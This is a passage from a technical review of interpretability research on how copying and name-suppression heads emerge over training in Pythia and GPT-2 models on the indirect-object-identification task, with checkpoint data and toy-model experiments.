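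Adding the final component's matrix to head 6.6 in the earlier checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition. This edit is narrower than the weight transplant because it changes the head's OV matrix by only one rank-1 term, and the early weights still determine the head's attention. Both experiments suggest that later parts of an early checkpoint can respond to an inhibition signal before the model produces a good one itself.

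### Why the two studies name different heads

For the same finished model, one study identifies head 6.6 and the other head 8.9. They selected heads by different tests, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

Merullo and colleagues looked for a head that changes the behavior of a mover head. Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head with the largest total effect on the logit difference, by any route. A head can have a large total effect by directly lowering the repeated name's score, without redirecting any other head. Head 8.9 seems to do this at least partly, because its output points strongly away from the repeated name's output direction. That would make it a case of output suppression, although a head in layer 8 could also influence the mover heads in layer 9.

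Backup heads could also make head 6.6 look unimportant on the second test by compensating for its removal. Neither study reports replacing head 8.9's output while holding the mover heads' attention fixed, which would settle how head 8.9 works.

The 21 heads that promoted the wrong name in Pythia-160M at step 2,000 include head 6.6 and head 4.11, the induction head that feeds component 6.6.2 in the finished model. Head 6.6 may therefore have changed roles during training. Dahiya and Blondin found that the 21 heads as a group eventually became helpful in this model, but they did not report how head 6.6 changed individually.

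### Couplings between heads during training

The communication map gives a view of the whole model over the same period. Wang computed the coupling coefficient for every pair of heads at several checkpoints and counted the pairs above and below chance. The results for Pythia-160M were:

| Step | Key composition | Query composition | Value composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% above, 2% below | 3% above, 2% below | 3% above, 2% below |
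| 1,000 | 61% above, 0% below | 73% above, 0% below | 15% above, 7% below |
| 4,000 | 48% above, 17% below | 66% above, 8% below | 22% above, 45% below |
| 143,000 | 50% above, 27% below | 65% above, 16% below | 21% above, 63% below |

Couplings above chance appear within the first 1,000 steps, before the floor. Most couplings below chance develop later. Wang dates their appearance to between steps 1,000 and 4,000, although 7% of value-composition pairs were already below chance at step 1,000.

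Pythia-2.8B follows the same order more slowly. At step 1,000, it had no pairs below chance for any kind of composition. For value composition, the share of pairs below chance was 9% at step 4,000 and 50% at the end of training.

The couplings below chance and the late growth of suppression may have separate causes, although head 8.9 also becomes active between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Pairs below chance communicate weakly, which is not the same as inhibition, and Wang did not test whether these couplings affect the IOI task. The early rise is more useful for determining when inhibition is learned, because it shows that many heads are already aligned with one another while the model still gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

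### The same order in other models

Dahiya and Blondin looked for the same pattern in two GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained independently. At step 1,500, both models gave the repeated name the higher logit, with logit differences of −1.475 and −1.741. Replacing the head that later became the main suppressing head changed these values by about −0.002. In the finished models, replacing the same head lowered the logit difference by 1.928 and 1.506.

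The order of development was the same in both models, although the suppressing heads differed (10.10 in one and 10.7 in the other). This agrees with *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024), which found that the general algorithm and the roles of its parts can stay the same across training and model size while the components in those roles change.

The evidence from other models is less specific because the researchers did not trace copying or suppressing heads in them. Replacing the stream at S2 helped early and hurt late in Pythia-6.9B, Pythia-12B and OLMo-1B, but the early gain in OLMo-1B was only 0.045. The pattern also appeared on only some other tasks. When a prompt stated facts about two countries and then asked about the first, the tested model's accuracy fell to 8.3% at step 3,000 before recovering to 91.7%. There was no such reversal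 on subject-verb agreement.

### Sudden learning of attention patterns

Head 8.9's attention to S2 rose from under 1% to 85% between two neighboring checkpoints. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied jumps of this kind in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten training runs for each size. For IOI and other tasks, the researchers identified the first checkpoint at which a model's top prediction on a prompt was correct. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different time in each run, and larger models acquired it more often and, on average, earlier.

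The researchers then inserted the attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it and chose the 16 heads for which this helped most. Patching those heads together recovered much of the gap in the probability of the right answer, while patching only a few recovered less. The recovery would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts, because they chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt. Still, it suggests that the earlier checkpoint lacked mainly the right attention patterns and already had much of what it needed after attending.

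Baherwani and colleagues would not have detected the period when the model prefers the wrong name, because they count a model as successful only when the right name is its top prediction out of the whole vocabulary. When the success rate is at its floor, the top prediction is almost never either name. Their measure would show failure followed by success, whereas a direct comparison between the two names shows the model getting worse before it gets better.

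### Why copying might come first

The Pythia results don't explain why copying develops before suppression. There may be nothing to suppress until the model has learned to copy. Or the order may come from the training data, because copying an earlier word is usually a good guess and the exceptions are rarer. Dahiya and Blondin tested the second idea in models they trained from scratch.

In the simplest version, tiny models were trained on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of the sequences, all three symbols differed and the right answer was the last one. In the rest, the third symbol repeated the first and the right answer was the middle one, as in "a, b, a" followed by "b". All ten models fell below chance on the rarer sequences before learning them. In nine of the models, disturbing the repeated symbol helped early in training and hurt later. A common copying rule with rare exceptions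 is therefore enough to produce the pattern, though these models may not solve the task as Pythia does.

A second experiment mixed IOI-style sentences into ordinary text while training an eight-layer model. The result depended on how many there were:

| Share of IOI-style sequences | Below 50% after training began? | Final accuracy on new names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | yes, with no recovery | 28.3% |
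| 5% | yes, then recovered | 90.3% |
| 15% | yes, then recovered | 91.0% |
| 30% | no | 75.7% |

With 30%, the model got every prompt right when the names came from its training examples but did worse on new names. So a model can learn the task without the dip, but in this setup the models that went through the dip generalized better.

Adhikari's 2025 study of minimal circuits trained models without MLPs on symbolic prompts instead of ordinary text. There were only 60 prompts, each six tokens long, and every training batch contained all of them. The two-head model's perfect accuracy therefore doesn't measure how well it handles new names. Without position vectors, the same model reached only about 70%.

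Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. At S2, the first layer's head attends more to one of the two earlier names, depending on their order. The second layer uses the resulting output mainly in its queries and keys. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the repetition signal also passes through the inhibition heads' values.

The checkpoint results suggest another reason for pretrained models' longer pathway, besides the many other tasks they must learn. A model trained on ordinary text may already have strong copying heads when it learns the exceptions, and so adds suppression on top of them. Adhikari's models never had to unlearn general copying. But the study analyzed only the trained models, not their checkpoints, so it can't show whether copying also came first in them.
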